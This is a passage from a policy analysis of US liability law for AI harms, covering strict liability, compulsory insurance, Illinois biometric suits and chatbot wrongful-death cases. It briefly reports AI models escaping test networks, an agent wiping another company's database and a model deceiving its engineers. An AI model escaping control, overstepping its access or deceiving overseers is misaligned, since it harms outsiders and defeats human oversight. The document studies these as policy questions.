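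Large damages also give companies a reason to hide what they know. OpenAI might not have admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack if the admission could have cost it $10 billion. Even under ordinary negligence law, an engineer's memo about a weakness can become evidence against her employer, so lawyers may advise her not to write it. This is a better argument for combining liability with reporting duties and heavy penalties for concealment than for abandoning liability, because companies also have other motives for hiding accidents, such as protecting their reputation.

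Finally, developers don't capture all the benefits of their products. Suppose an agent causes $5 million a year in expected harm and brings $20 million in benefits, of which the developer earns $4 million in profit before any damages. Society gains a net $15 million, but under strict liability the developer would lose $1 million and withdraw the agent. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer could keep selling it. Supporters of strict liability can answer that governments have better ways to reward useful inventions, such as research grants, than making accident victims bear the cost. That seems right in principle, though Congress would have to provide the grants.

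### Can insurers make developers safer?

Compulsory insurance could replace a bill too large for any developer to pay with a yearly premium it could afford. If an insurer covered the whole $50 billion loss from the disaster, a fair premium would be $50 million a year without the isolated network and $25 million with it. A developer with $5 billion could afford either premium, and spending $10 million on the network would save it $15 million a year overall.

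Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can check the developer's network and lower the premium for good precautions. Otherwise the premium stays the same whatever the developer does, and the developer has less to lose from an accident because the insurer will pay. Economists call this moral hazard. Shavell warns that compulsory insurance can make companies less careful when insurers can't observe their precautions.

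The evidence from other industries is mixed. Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and computer failures, is probably the closest comparison. In 2017, the WannaCry cyberattack caused about $60 million in insured losses, and the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion. Cyber insurers still paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year, a lower share than before. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, takes this as evidence that insurers can price even unfamiliar disasters fairly well.

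But an insurer can also make money without making its customers safer, by charging more, limiting its payments or excluding the worst losses. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose work Trout discusses, argue from the cyber insurance market that insurers will struggle to price the risk at a particular AI company. Premiums would then depend mostly on things that are easy to check, such as a company's size and industry, so a developer might get no discount for isolating its test network.

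Trout replies that insurers have other tools. Cyber insurers often refuse to cover a company unless it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), and an AI insurer could similarly require protection against malicious instructions. Even a crude premium would discourage a company from expanding a risky activity. Trout also acknowledges that insurers sometimes encourage box-ticking or help customers hide information to avoid liability. Competition can also weaken insurers' efforts to reduce risk, because an insurer that pays to make its customers safer may lose them to a cheaper rival.

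Insurers seem to do better when they specialise. American Nuclear Insurers, the main liability insurer of US nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts its prices according to what it finds. But those plants also need a federal licence, so they don't show that insurers can replace a regulator. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that a legal cap on what nuclear operators owe may help victims get paid quickly but does not limit the damage an accident can do. Environmental law provides better evidence for compulsory insurance. Research cited by Trout found that companies with few assets took less care and that insurance requirements could improve the results.

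Trout proposes requiring a few frontier AI developers to carry at least about $2 billion in cover for named catastrophes. A developer could not use an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million, so developers would need to form a jointly owned insurer, or the government would force existing insurers to share the risk. A joint insurer could borrow engineers from the developers and pay for safety research that benefits them all.

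With $2 billion of cover, the isolated network would still not be worth buying. The developer would save $1 million a year on its premium and another $2.5 million on the risk to its own assets, far less than the network's $10 million cost. With $20 billion of cover, the combined saving would be $12.5 million and the network would be worth buying. Trout's case depends less on the premium than on creating an organisation whose only job is to understand these risks. Such an organisation could be valuable, but it looks a lot like a private regulator, and Congress could create a public regulator to do the same job.

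Existing insurance policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and these exclusions cover many of the disasters people fear most. There are also losses that no insurer could cover on any terms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that no legal system would be left to collect damages after an existential catastrophe, so a developer could lose only money it had posted in advance. The threat of liability might still make a developer more cautious, because it can't know beforehand whether a failure would be existential.

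Money may also matter less to these companies than the model assumes. Trout suspects that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, since both believe they are in a race that could decide humanity's future. If he is right, a rule backed by the power to stop a dangerous test would change their behaviour more than having to pay more in damages.

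### Which harms suit lawsuits?

Shavell's conditions lead to different answers for different harms. The table applies them, assuming that the law allows the claims in question.

| Harm | Could victims prove who caused it? | Could the developer pay? | Main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent wipes another company's database | Often, if the logs survive | Usually | Lawsuits |
| A chatbot contributes to one person's death | They know the company, but the cause may be disputed | Usually | Lawsuits, with advance rules for known dangers |
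| Millions of users lose a few dollars each | Few would bother | Usually | Public enforcement or class actions |
| Hiring software unfairly rejects applicants | Rarely, without the employer's data | Usually | Required testing, then lawsuits |
| A cyberattack costs several billion dollars | Sometimes | Only larger companies | Regulation and lawsuits, with compulsory insurance |
| An engineered pandemic or a lasting loss of control | Perhaps not | No | Regulation in advance |

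The threat of a lawsuit works best when the harm is moderate, the victim can find the company, and the developer knows better than any official how to prevent the harm from happening again. Strict liability fits best when the victim is an outsider and the company's precautions are hard to see. A negligence standard is easier to justify for products with large benefits to the public.

For the worst disasters, a binding rule to isolate test networks would save society $25 million for every $10 million spent, however much money the developer had, and it would apply before an accident happened. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reports that scholars who favour regulation make this point more generally, arguing that advance rules can prevent harm and give the public a say in how AI systems are designed. But the rule has to be right, so Shavell's condition about knowledge is a reason to prefer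 requirements that officials can revise to detailed technical standards.

Congress can use both regulation and liability to address the same danger. A regulator might require isolated networks but miss another weakness that the developer's engineers know about. If the developer remains liable for escapes, it has a reason to fix that weakness too. A law that gave companies immunity for passing an audit would remove that reason, however good the audit was.

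## What have private rights of action done under other US laws?

Private rights of action are common in US privacy, consumer and civil rights law, and their record can be used to test predictions about AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation* (Goldberg and Hansen, 2025) is the fullest attempt to use that record to argue against AI lawsuits. The Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank, released the paper on 14 October 2025. Both authors work at Shook Hardy & Bacon, a law firm best known for defending companies. They call private suits to enforce AI rules "vigilante actions". They argue that private lawyers should sue only to compensate injured people, and that existing law already lets them do that.

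The paper makes several factual claims:

- Lawyers sue over technical violations that harmed nobody.
- The lawyers get most of the benefit.
- Companies settle weak claims because fighting them costs too much.
- Government enforcement is faster and fairer.
- State AI bills that included a private right of action have failed.

The last claim was out of date when the paper appeared, because California's governor had signed a law on companion chatbots a day earlier that lets injured people sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (2026) also refers to 2025 laws that created new private rights of action over AI. The other claims rely heavily on what happened in Illinois.

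### Fingerprints in Illinois

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008. Before a company collects someone's fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of the face, hand or eye, it must tell that person in writing that it is collecting the data, why it wants the data and how long it will keep them, and it must get a written release. No state agency enforces the law, but anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, or for their actual loss if that is greater. A winning plaintiff can also recover legal fees.

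Hardly anyone sued under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act until 2015. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp* (2019), an amusement park had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for his season pass without giving him or his mother written notice. The park argued that he had suffered no injury. The Illinois Supreme Court held that he could sue without one, because losing control of his biometric data was the harm that the legislature wanted to prevent. The court also thought that compliance "should not be difficult", and that the prospect of paying damages gave companies the strongest reason to comply.

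In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), workers at a restaurant chain had to scan a fingerprint to use company computers and see their pay stubs. The Illinois Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that every scan without consent was a separate violation, which increased the damages companies could face. White Castle estimated that it could owe $17 billion to 9,500 workers. The majority replied that judges could award less and that nothing in the law suggested legislators meant to destroy businesses, and it asked the legislature to clarify the rules on damages. The dissenters pointed out that the ruling gave workers a reason to delay suing, since their claims would grow with each scan.

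Goldberg and Hansen describe White Castle's alleged fault as "inadequate disclosures". The manager who sued made the more serious allegation that the company had not asked for her consent until 2018, ten years after the law took effect. White Castle could easily have complied, though the penalty for not doing so was absurdly large.

In August 2024 the Illinois legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection of the same biometric data by the same company. Under that limit, White Castle's 9,500 workers could have claimed between $9.5 million and $47.5 million for the collection of their fingerprints. The amendment also clarified that people could consent electronically. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the limit to cases that were already pending. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* explains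 that the court did so because the amendment changed the remedy but did not change the companies' duties. Illinois state courts don't have to follow that ruling, but Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reported that experts expected it to reduce settlements.

The law firm Duane Morris, which defends companies in class actions, has counted the suits each year. The table uses its figures as reported by Legal Newsline (2026).

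| Year | New class actions | What happened that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Fewer than 60 | Workers were starting to sue over time clocks |
| 2019 | More than 300 | The *Rosenbach* ruling |
| 2022 | 362 | The first jury verdict, for $228 million |
| 2023 | 417 | The *Cothron* ruling |
| 2024 | 427 | The amendment, in August |
| 2025 | 150 | The first full year under the new limit |

BIPA suits fell by 65% in 2025, and the value of settlements fell from $206 million to $136.6 million. Duane Morris thinks lawyers turned to statutes that paid better. That fits earlier years, when suits rose as the courts made them more valuable. But in Lexology's *BIPA complaints fall after 2024 amendment, but privacy risks remain* (2025), lawyers said other factors had also contributed. More companies may have started asking for consent, which would leave fewer to sue.

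### Who got the money?

Goldberg and Hansen report that lawyers received $11.5 million from these cases on average while their clients received $506. The figures come from Harger's *Who Benefits from BIPA?* (2023), a study for the Chamber of Progress, which Bloomberg Law's *Most Illinois Biometric Privacy Suits Hit Employers, Study Finds* (2023) describes as a big tech industry group. They cover only eight settlements, all in consumer cases, although 88% of the suits Harger found were about workers' time clocks.

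The comparison is also between one client's payment and the fees of a law firm that represented thousands. Suppose a company pays $10 million to settle a case on behalf of 100,000 people, the lawyers take 30%, and 9% of the class members send in a claim form. The lawyers get $3 million, and the 9,000 claimants share $7 million, or about $778 each before administrative costs. Together the claimants receive more than twice as much as the firm, even though each person's share is a tiny fraction of the firm's fee.

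Those percentages are realistic. Harger found that the settlements capped legal fees at an average of 30% of the fund, and cited 9% as the median share of class members who file a claim. The paper's statement that lawyers would "keep the statutory penalties for themselves" is therefore wrong about Illinois. It would be fairer to complain that about nine in ten class members got nothing, even though the settlement usually ended their right to sue.

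Facebook paid the most, $650 million, over software that suggested names for the faces in users' photos. TikTok paid $92 million. After a judge threw out a $228 million award against it, the railway company BNSF paid $75 million over truck drivers' fingerprints. *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) also describes a $15.3 million settlement by Kronos, which supplied time clocks to other companies. The Kronos case matters for AI because most model developers are also suppliers. But other judges have dismissed claims against suppliers that only provided the technology or stored the data.

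Harger found that 57% of the consumer suits ended in dismissal. We can't tell from this whether companies paid to end weak cases, because a dismissal can mean either that the claim was hopeless or that the company settled privately. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *A Bad Match* says that most of the defendants were small businesses, which would find it hardest to pay for a defence. But in the federal cases that Fensom and colleagues studied, many defendants were technology suppliers, and workers brought 58% of the suits. Workers may sue more often because they can't easily refuse to use their employer's time clock.

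There is better evidence that lawyers' interests can distort a settlement. Clearview AI built a facial recognition database from billions of online photos and could not afford a large payout. The lawyers negotiated a deal that would have given the class a stake in the company's future value, but a federal appeals court rejected it in July 2026. According to *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say* (Bilyk, 2026), the judges thought the deal was designed largely to preserve the lawyers' chance of a big payment later.

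### Did companies change their behaviour?

Some companies changed their practices under Illinois's biometric privacy law. White Castle began asking workers for consent in 2018, according to the plaintiff who sued it, soon after other Illinois workers had started to sue their employers. OnLabor counted more than 30 of these class actions by 2017. Google stopped offering a face recognition feature on its home cameras in Illinois, which protected people who had not consented but also took a useful feature away from people who would have.

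Facebook shut down its face recognition system worldwide in November 2021, eight months after a judge approved the settlement, and deleted the face data of more than a billion people. The company cited public concern and unclear regulation, so the lawsuit was probably only one of its reasons. A lawsuit more clearly changed Clearview's conduct. In 2022 the company settled a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union, which had sought a court order and not damages, by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide.

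Nobody seems to have measured how many Illinois employers obtained proper consent before and after the wave of lawsuits, so these examples can't show how much the law improved ordinary practice.

Texas passed a similar biometric law in 2009, but only the state attorney general can enforce it. The first suit under it came in 2022, against Facebook's parent company, Meta. Meta settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion, more than twice what private lawyers had won from it in Illinois. But for the 13 years before the suit, companies could ignore the Texas law with little risk.

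### A narrow right and a busy one

California's Consumer Privacy Act gives people rights to see and delete the data that companies hold about them, but they can sue only over certain data breaches. The stolen data must have been sensitive and unencrypted, and the company must have failed to take reasonable security measures. Statutory damages originally ranged from $100 to $750 per person per incident. Only the state can enforce the rest of the act.

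This avoids most suits over paperwork, but a breach affecting a million Californians could still cost a company $100 million to $750 million. Each claim requires a real theft, so a company can't owe that much for a badly worded notice.

For the rest of the act, Goldberg and Hansen cite Attorney General Bonta, who said in 2021 that 75% of the companies his office warned had fixed the problem. That is decent evidence that warnings work for mistakes a company can easily correct, but it is a regulator's account of its own first year and covers only the companies his office noticed. Meanwhile, many private lawyers have turned to a 1967 California wiretapping law, which provides $5,000 per violation, to sue over tracking and chat tools on websites. Limiting the right to sue in a new AI statute would achieve less if an older statute allowed much the same claim.

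The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 lets people who receive certain unwanted marketing calls or texts claim $500 for each, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. According to Goldberg and Hansen, plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases in 2024, 67% more than in 2023. In one case, a jury found that a seller of weight-loss products had made about 1.85 million illegal calls, which at $500 each came to $925 million. An appeals court upheld the finding of liability but told the trial judge to consider whether the total was unconstitutionally large.

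Some of these cases do concern real nuisances. Thomas Krakauer had put his number on the national do-not-call list, but a sales agent for Dish Network, a television company, kept calling him. He sued on behalf of others in the same position and won $61 million. Government enforcement has often been weak by comparison. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that the Federal Communications Commission had fined robocallers $208 million since 2015 and collected $6,790.

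Yet Americans still receive tens of billions of automated calls a year. Scammers who hide their identity or operate abroad have little to fear from a class action, so lawyers concentrate on established companies that can pay. Some of those companies deliberately pestered people, while others texted customers who they thought had agreed. A private right of action for AI may similarly lead to lawsuits against well-known developers, while people who anonymously publish modified models escape liability.

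### How much enforcement do private lawyers do?

In *The Litigation State* (2010), the political scientist Sean Farhang counted 1.65 million lawsuits to enforce federal statutes over about a decade. Private parties brought 97% of them. That share somewhat overstates the importance of private suits, because agencies also act without going to court and a single government case can change a whole industry. But it shows that private enforcement is a normal part of federal law.

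Farhang also found that Congress was more likely to encourage private suits, for example by making losing defendants pay the plaintiff's legal fees, when it disagreed with the president and doubted that his agencies would enforce the law. That fits the situation from January 2027 quite well, with Democrats running Congress and President Trump running the agencies, though Trump could veto the bill. Frotman and Kaufman argue more generally in *Want “State Capacity”?* that a government with weak agencies needs private rights of action to achieve its aims.

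The money plaintiffs can recover strongly affects how many people sue. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 let victims of deliberate job discrimination claim damages for distress, and sometimes punitive damages. Federal job discrimination suits rose from about 8,400 in 1990 to about 23,700 in 1998, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, though a new law on disability discrimination accounts for part of the increase. The prospect of recovering legal fees can be enough to prompt lawsuits. Federal disability law gives private plaintiffs no damages over inaccessible hotels and shops, but one woman who had no plans to stay at the hotels she sued filed more than 600 suits in five years over hotel websites that left out accessibility information.

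Some statutes let the government screen private lawsuits. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower who knows that a company has cheated the government can file a suit in secret. The Justice Department investigates, then decides whether to take over the case, let the whistleblower pursue it or ask the judge to dismiss it. If the case succeeds, the whistleblower usually gets between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. In *Harnessing the Private Attorney General* (2012), the law professor David Freeman Engstrom studied more than 4,000 of these suits and found that law firms that specialised in them tended to do better than newcomers. This is evidence against the idea that the specialists were filing weak cases in bulk.

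This partly addresses Goldberg and Hansen's complaint that private lawyers lack a prosecutor's judgment, because a prosecutor looks at every case. It also makes private suits somewhat less independent, since an administration friendly to a developer could ask a judge to dismiss the suit.

### The need for a concrete injury

Under *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the Constitution bars federal courts from awarding damages without a concrete injury, which limits what Congress can achieve with any of these designs. TransUnion, a credit company, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people, including Sergio Ramirez, who found out when a car dealer refused to sell to him. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court let only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to outside businesses claim damages for the false label. It held that the other 6,332 had not suffered a concrete injury from the label because their reports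 had not been sent to any outside business.

The Court asks whether the plaintiff's harm closely resembles one that American courts have traditionally recognised. A false accusation resembles defamation when a company sends it to a car dealer, but not while it stays in the company's files. A risk of future harm may justify a court order to prevent that harm, but the risk alone is not enough for damages.

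In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a man sued over errors in his online profile. The Supreme Court sent the case back to a lower court, which decided in 2017 that his injury was concrete enough. Goldberg and Hansen overstate the Supreme Court's ruling when they write that it held the case should be dismissed. *TransUnion* later made the rule stricter, but a violation that causes no financial loss can still count as a concrete injury if it resembles a traditional wrong.

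An Illinois case shows which AI claims federal courts might hear. Christine Bryant used a vending machine at work that identified customers by their fingerprints. She sued its owner, Compass Group, for taking her fingerprint without written consent and for failing to publish a policy on how long it kept such data. In 2020 a federal appeals court let her pursue the consent claim because the company had invaded her own privacy. It would not hear the policy claim, because the company owed that duty to the public and she had not shown that the failure harmed her personally.

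A developer's duty to publish a safety framework looks much more like the policy than the consent form. If Congress let anyone sue over a missing framework, a federal court would probably still dismiss a suit by someone who was only annoyed that it was missing.

State courts can be more generous to plaintiffs than federal courts. Illinois courts hear biometric claims that federal courts reject, so defendants have moved cases to federal court and then gotten them dismissed, as Fensom and colleagues found. California became stricter in 2004, when voters required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property to sue under its unfair competition law, after lawyers had sued car dealers for writing "APR" instead of "annual percentage rate". A federal AI law that let people sue without an injury would therefore work in some states and not in others, unless Congress found a way around the problem.

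### Five developers or thousands of employers?

Illinois relied on private lawyers to police thousands of employers that no agency would have had the staff to inspect. That reason for private enforcement is weaker for frontier AI, because a small agency could monitor the five or so leading laboratories. Farhang's reason still applies and may be stronger, because an agency that oversees so few powerful companies is exposed to capture, and its political superiors might tell it to leave them alone.

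The risk that a company will pay to end a weak case also depends on its size. A nail salon facing a $50,000 legal bill may settle a bad claim for $10,000. A frontier developer can easily afford to defend itself, and might prefer to if settling would attract more suits. But it may have far more users than any Illinois employer has workers. If a chatbot with 100 million American users omitted a required notice and the law provided $1,000 per person, the developer would owe $100 billion, even if the omission hurt no one. The Illinois amendment would not reduce that total, because it limits how often each person can recover but not how many people can.

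Congress has dealt with this problem before by capping statutory damages in class actions under the Truth in Lending Act at $1 million or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. A $1 million cap would be too small to matter to a frontier developer, but a cap set as a share of revenue could hurt without being ruinous. The AI LEAD Act avoids the problem by requiring an injury and setting no fixed sum per violation, so much of Goldberg and Hansen's evidence does not apply to it. The evidence applies better to a law like the AI Civil Rights Act, which would cover large numbers of employers and landlords, many without a lawyer on staff.

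Breaches of an AI reporting law can also be harder for outsiders to see. Every White Castle worker knew whether she had signed a consent form, so a lawyer could build a case from one conversation. Almost nobody outside an AI laboratory knows whether it has failed to report that a model deceived its engineers. If Congress let the public sue over any breach, lawyers would find the visible mistakes, such as a document published a week late, and miss the hidden ones that matter more. A right modelled on the False Claims Act would work better for hidden breaches, because it pays insiders who know what happened. Those insiders would also need protection from being fired, which the FRONTIER Act does not give them.

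## What can people harmed by AI already sue for?

People harmed by AI can already bring tort claims under state law, and several existing statutes give them other rights to sue. By 1 December 2026, 33 lawsuits over harm linked to ChatGPT were proceeding together before one San Francisco judge, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No jury appears to have decided a case over a death linked to a chatbot, so the evidence on how such claims fare comes from early rulings and settlements.

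| Case | What the plaintiff alleges | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A chatbot app contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | The parties settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT coached a 16-year-old to kill himself | One of the coordinated San Francisco cases, apparently with no trial date |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of a man who had killed his mother | A federal judge refused to pause the case in April 2026 |
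| *Gavalas v. Google* | Gemini drew a Florida man into violent delusions and suicide | Google asked for dismissal in May 2026 |
| Florida State University shooting suit | ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack | OpenAI asked for dismissal, and the plaintiff has replied |

### Is a chatbot a product?

Most of these plaintiffs claim both negligence and product liability. Product liability, which is strict in many states, depends on whether the product had a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning. In California, once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused her injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

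These rules cover products, and courts have usually refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court held that product liability did not apply to the book's contents. A chatbot is harder to classify because it is software that produces words.

*Garcia* is the leading decision on this question. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. She sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the case continue, including the wrongful death and consumer protection claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*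 (2025).

Conway held that the app counts as a product if the alleged defect lies in its design rather than in the ideas it expresses (Winston & Strawn, *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*). A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. A character's opinion about death looks more like an idea, but the developer trained the model that produced it, so design and ideas will often be hard to separate.

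No appeals court reviewed the ruling. Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal in July 2025, according to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), and the settlement then ended the case. Other judges are free to disagree with her. OpenAI argues in the San Francisco cases that ChatGPT is a service, and Google argues that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuited to product liability, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

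If the companies win this argument, the families will lose their strict liability claims but can still sue for negligence, because a company can provide a service carelessly. Social media cases may also encourage the families. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that verdicts in New Mexico and California in March 2026 held social media companies liable for harm to minors.

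### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated their son from the people close to him, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

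Under California law, the Raines generally need to prove only that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in Adam's death, not that ChatGPT was the sole cause. But courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide, and a jury might think that Adam would have died anyway.

Many people at risk of suicide use chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million users, that would be 1.2 million people a week. Some of them would die whether or not ChatGPT made matters worse, so a family that sues must prove more than that the person talked to it beforehand. Chat logs can help because they show what the chatbot said and how the user responded.

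The newer cases raise different problems of proof. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, had no history of mental health problems, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family. If the evidence confirms this, OpenAI will find it harder to blame an earlier illness. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that another family alleges ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medicine before she died. A doctor may be able to say whether following that schedule would have been fatal, which is easier than determining why someone lost hope.

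Judges may also reach conflicting answers. In February 2026 a California court coordinated the first twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *Lyons* is proceeding separately in federal court, though a related state case concerns the same man's killing of his mother. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the federal judge saw "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything.

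The companies have changed their products while fighting these suits. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. Both companies also faced pressure from Congress and an FTC inquiry, so the lawsuits probably explain only part of the changes.

The claim that existing law is enough for users who are killed or seriously injured is plausible but unproven. Families can get into court, and some have obtained settlements, but nobody yet knows whether they can win at trial.

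### Free speech, Section 230 and terms of service

The broadest defence is that the First Amendment protects what chatbots say. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, which favours that view, explains that this defence would defeat most tort claims unless plaintiffs could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence. Conway did not accept the defence in *Garcia*, saying only that she was "not prepared" to treat the app's output as speech at that early stage. Even if another court does treat chatbot output as speech, a claim about a missing age check might survive because it doesn't depend on what the chatbot said.

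Section 230 looks like a weaker defence. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. A service that helped create or develop the information loses that protection, and a chatbot generates its own answers. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, has said that it will not protect content ChatGPT creates, according to Reason. The same article raises the counterargument that the chatbot might count as a separate provider of information, since its developer can't predict every answer. If a court accepted this argument, victims would have nobody to sue, because a chatbot has no money and is not a legal person.

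Courts have so far been reluctant to extend Section 230 in this way. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes a judge's decision to let a case continue on the theory that a platform's AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content. The ruling does not bind other courts, and a developer would have a better Section 230 defence if its chatbot had only quoted someone else's website.

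Warnings can protect a developer too. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement. Quinn Emanuel explains that the court ruled this way partly because OpenAI's disclaimers meant no reasonable reader would take the output as fact. A warning that answers may be wrong is a sensible response to false statements, but it does much less for a teenager who has become emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

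Companies also defend themselves with their terms of service. OpenAI argued in *Raine* that Adam had broken its terms, which barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm. At a Senate hearing in September 2025, a mother testifying as Jane Doe said that Character.AI had pushed her case into arbitration under a contract that limited its liability to $100. These terms are weakest against children, who can usually cancel their contracts, and against people who never agreed to them. An adult who loses money by following a chatbot's advice has a much harder time getting out of them.

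### Statutes that fix a minimum payment

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, lets some chatbot users sue without relying on product liability. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring at-risk users to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

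Anyone injured by a violation of California's SB 243 can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual loss, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The law doesn't say how to count violations. If a chatbot failed to mention a crisis line in 40 conversations with a user, the user's family might be able to claim $40,000 or only $1,000. Illinois had a similar dispute over fingerprint scans. New York's law on AI companions leaves enforcement to the state attorney general.

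Copyright law shows how powerful a fixed minimum for damages can be. Several authors sued Anthropic for downloading their books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Federal law provides statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful.

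The settlement covered roughly 480,000 books, so statutory damages could have ranged from $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book before legal fees, and to destroy the pirated files. The risk of a ruinous award gave it a strong reason to settle even though it had won the argument about training. Most people harmed by AI have no comparable right to statutory damages.

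### People and businesses that never used the AI

Some people harmed by a chatbot's user have sued the chatbot's developer. In one California case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and led him to harass her, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026). A woman whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting is also suing OpenAI. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

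Courts don't normally require a company to protect strangers from its customers, but there are exceptions. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. A chatbot developer is not a therapist, but a court might find the comparison persuasive if the developer's monitoring system flagged a user's plan to attack a named person and its staff did nothing. Uncomfortably, a developer that didn't monitor conversations would have a better defence.

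The obstacles are different for a business like the hotel chain in the earlier example, whose database was wiped by a travel agency's AI agent. Many states do not allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses. In 2019, for example, California's highest court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak nearby. The chain could argue that the wiped database was damaged property, but courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property.

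The chain could also try suing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The act lets a business sue over unauthorized access that causes at least $5,000 in losses within a year, including repair costs and income lost while a system is down. But the access must be intentional, and the chain's real complaint is that the developer designed its agent carelessly. The act expressly rules out claims for negligent software design.

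A recent ruling makes a hacking claim even harder to win. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser includes an AI assistant that can shop for users. On 4 August 2026, a federal appeals court held that Amazon would probably lose its hacking claim because the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's site. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the decision depended on the product's design, in which the user's browser contacted Amazon directly and Perplexity's servers never did.

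If the agent that attacked the hotel chain worked in the same way, the travel agency would be the one that accessed the server, but it had only asked for cheaper rooms. It wouldn't be clear that either the agency or the developer intended the break-in. If the agent ran on the developer's own servers, the developer might be the one that accessed the chain's server, but the chain would still have to prove intent. Mike Masnick of Techdirt reports that, for similar reasons, few lawyers expect the hacking law to apply to the summer's escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

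The victim may have other claims. The appeals court left websites free to enforce their terms of service, though an agent that breaks in through a security flaw may never have accepted them. Since January 2026, California has also barred developers and users from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but the plaintiff must still prove her case.

State officials have broader powers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly over allegedly unfounded statements about safety, and that Iowa added a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. Such cases may change how OpenAI tests its models, but they don't ensure that a hacked business gets its money back. Existing law leaves a serious gap for outsiders with financial losses.

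### Discrimination

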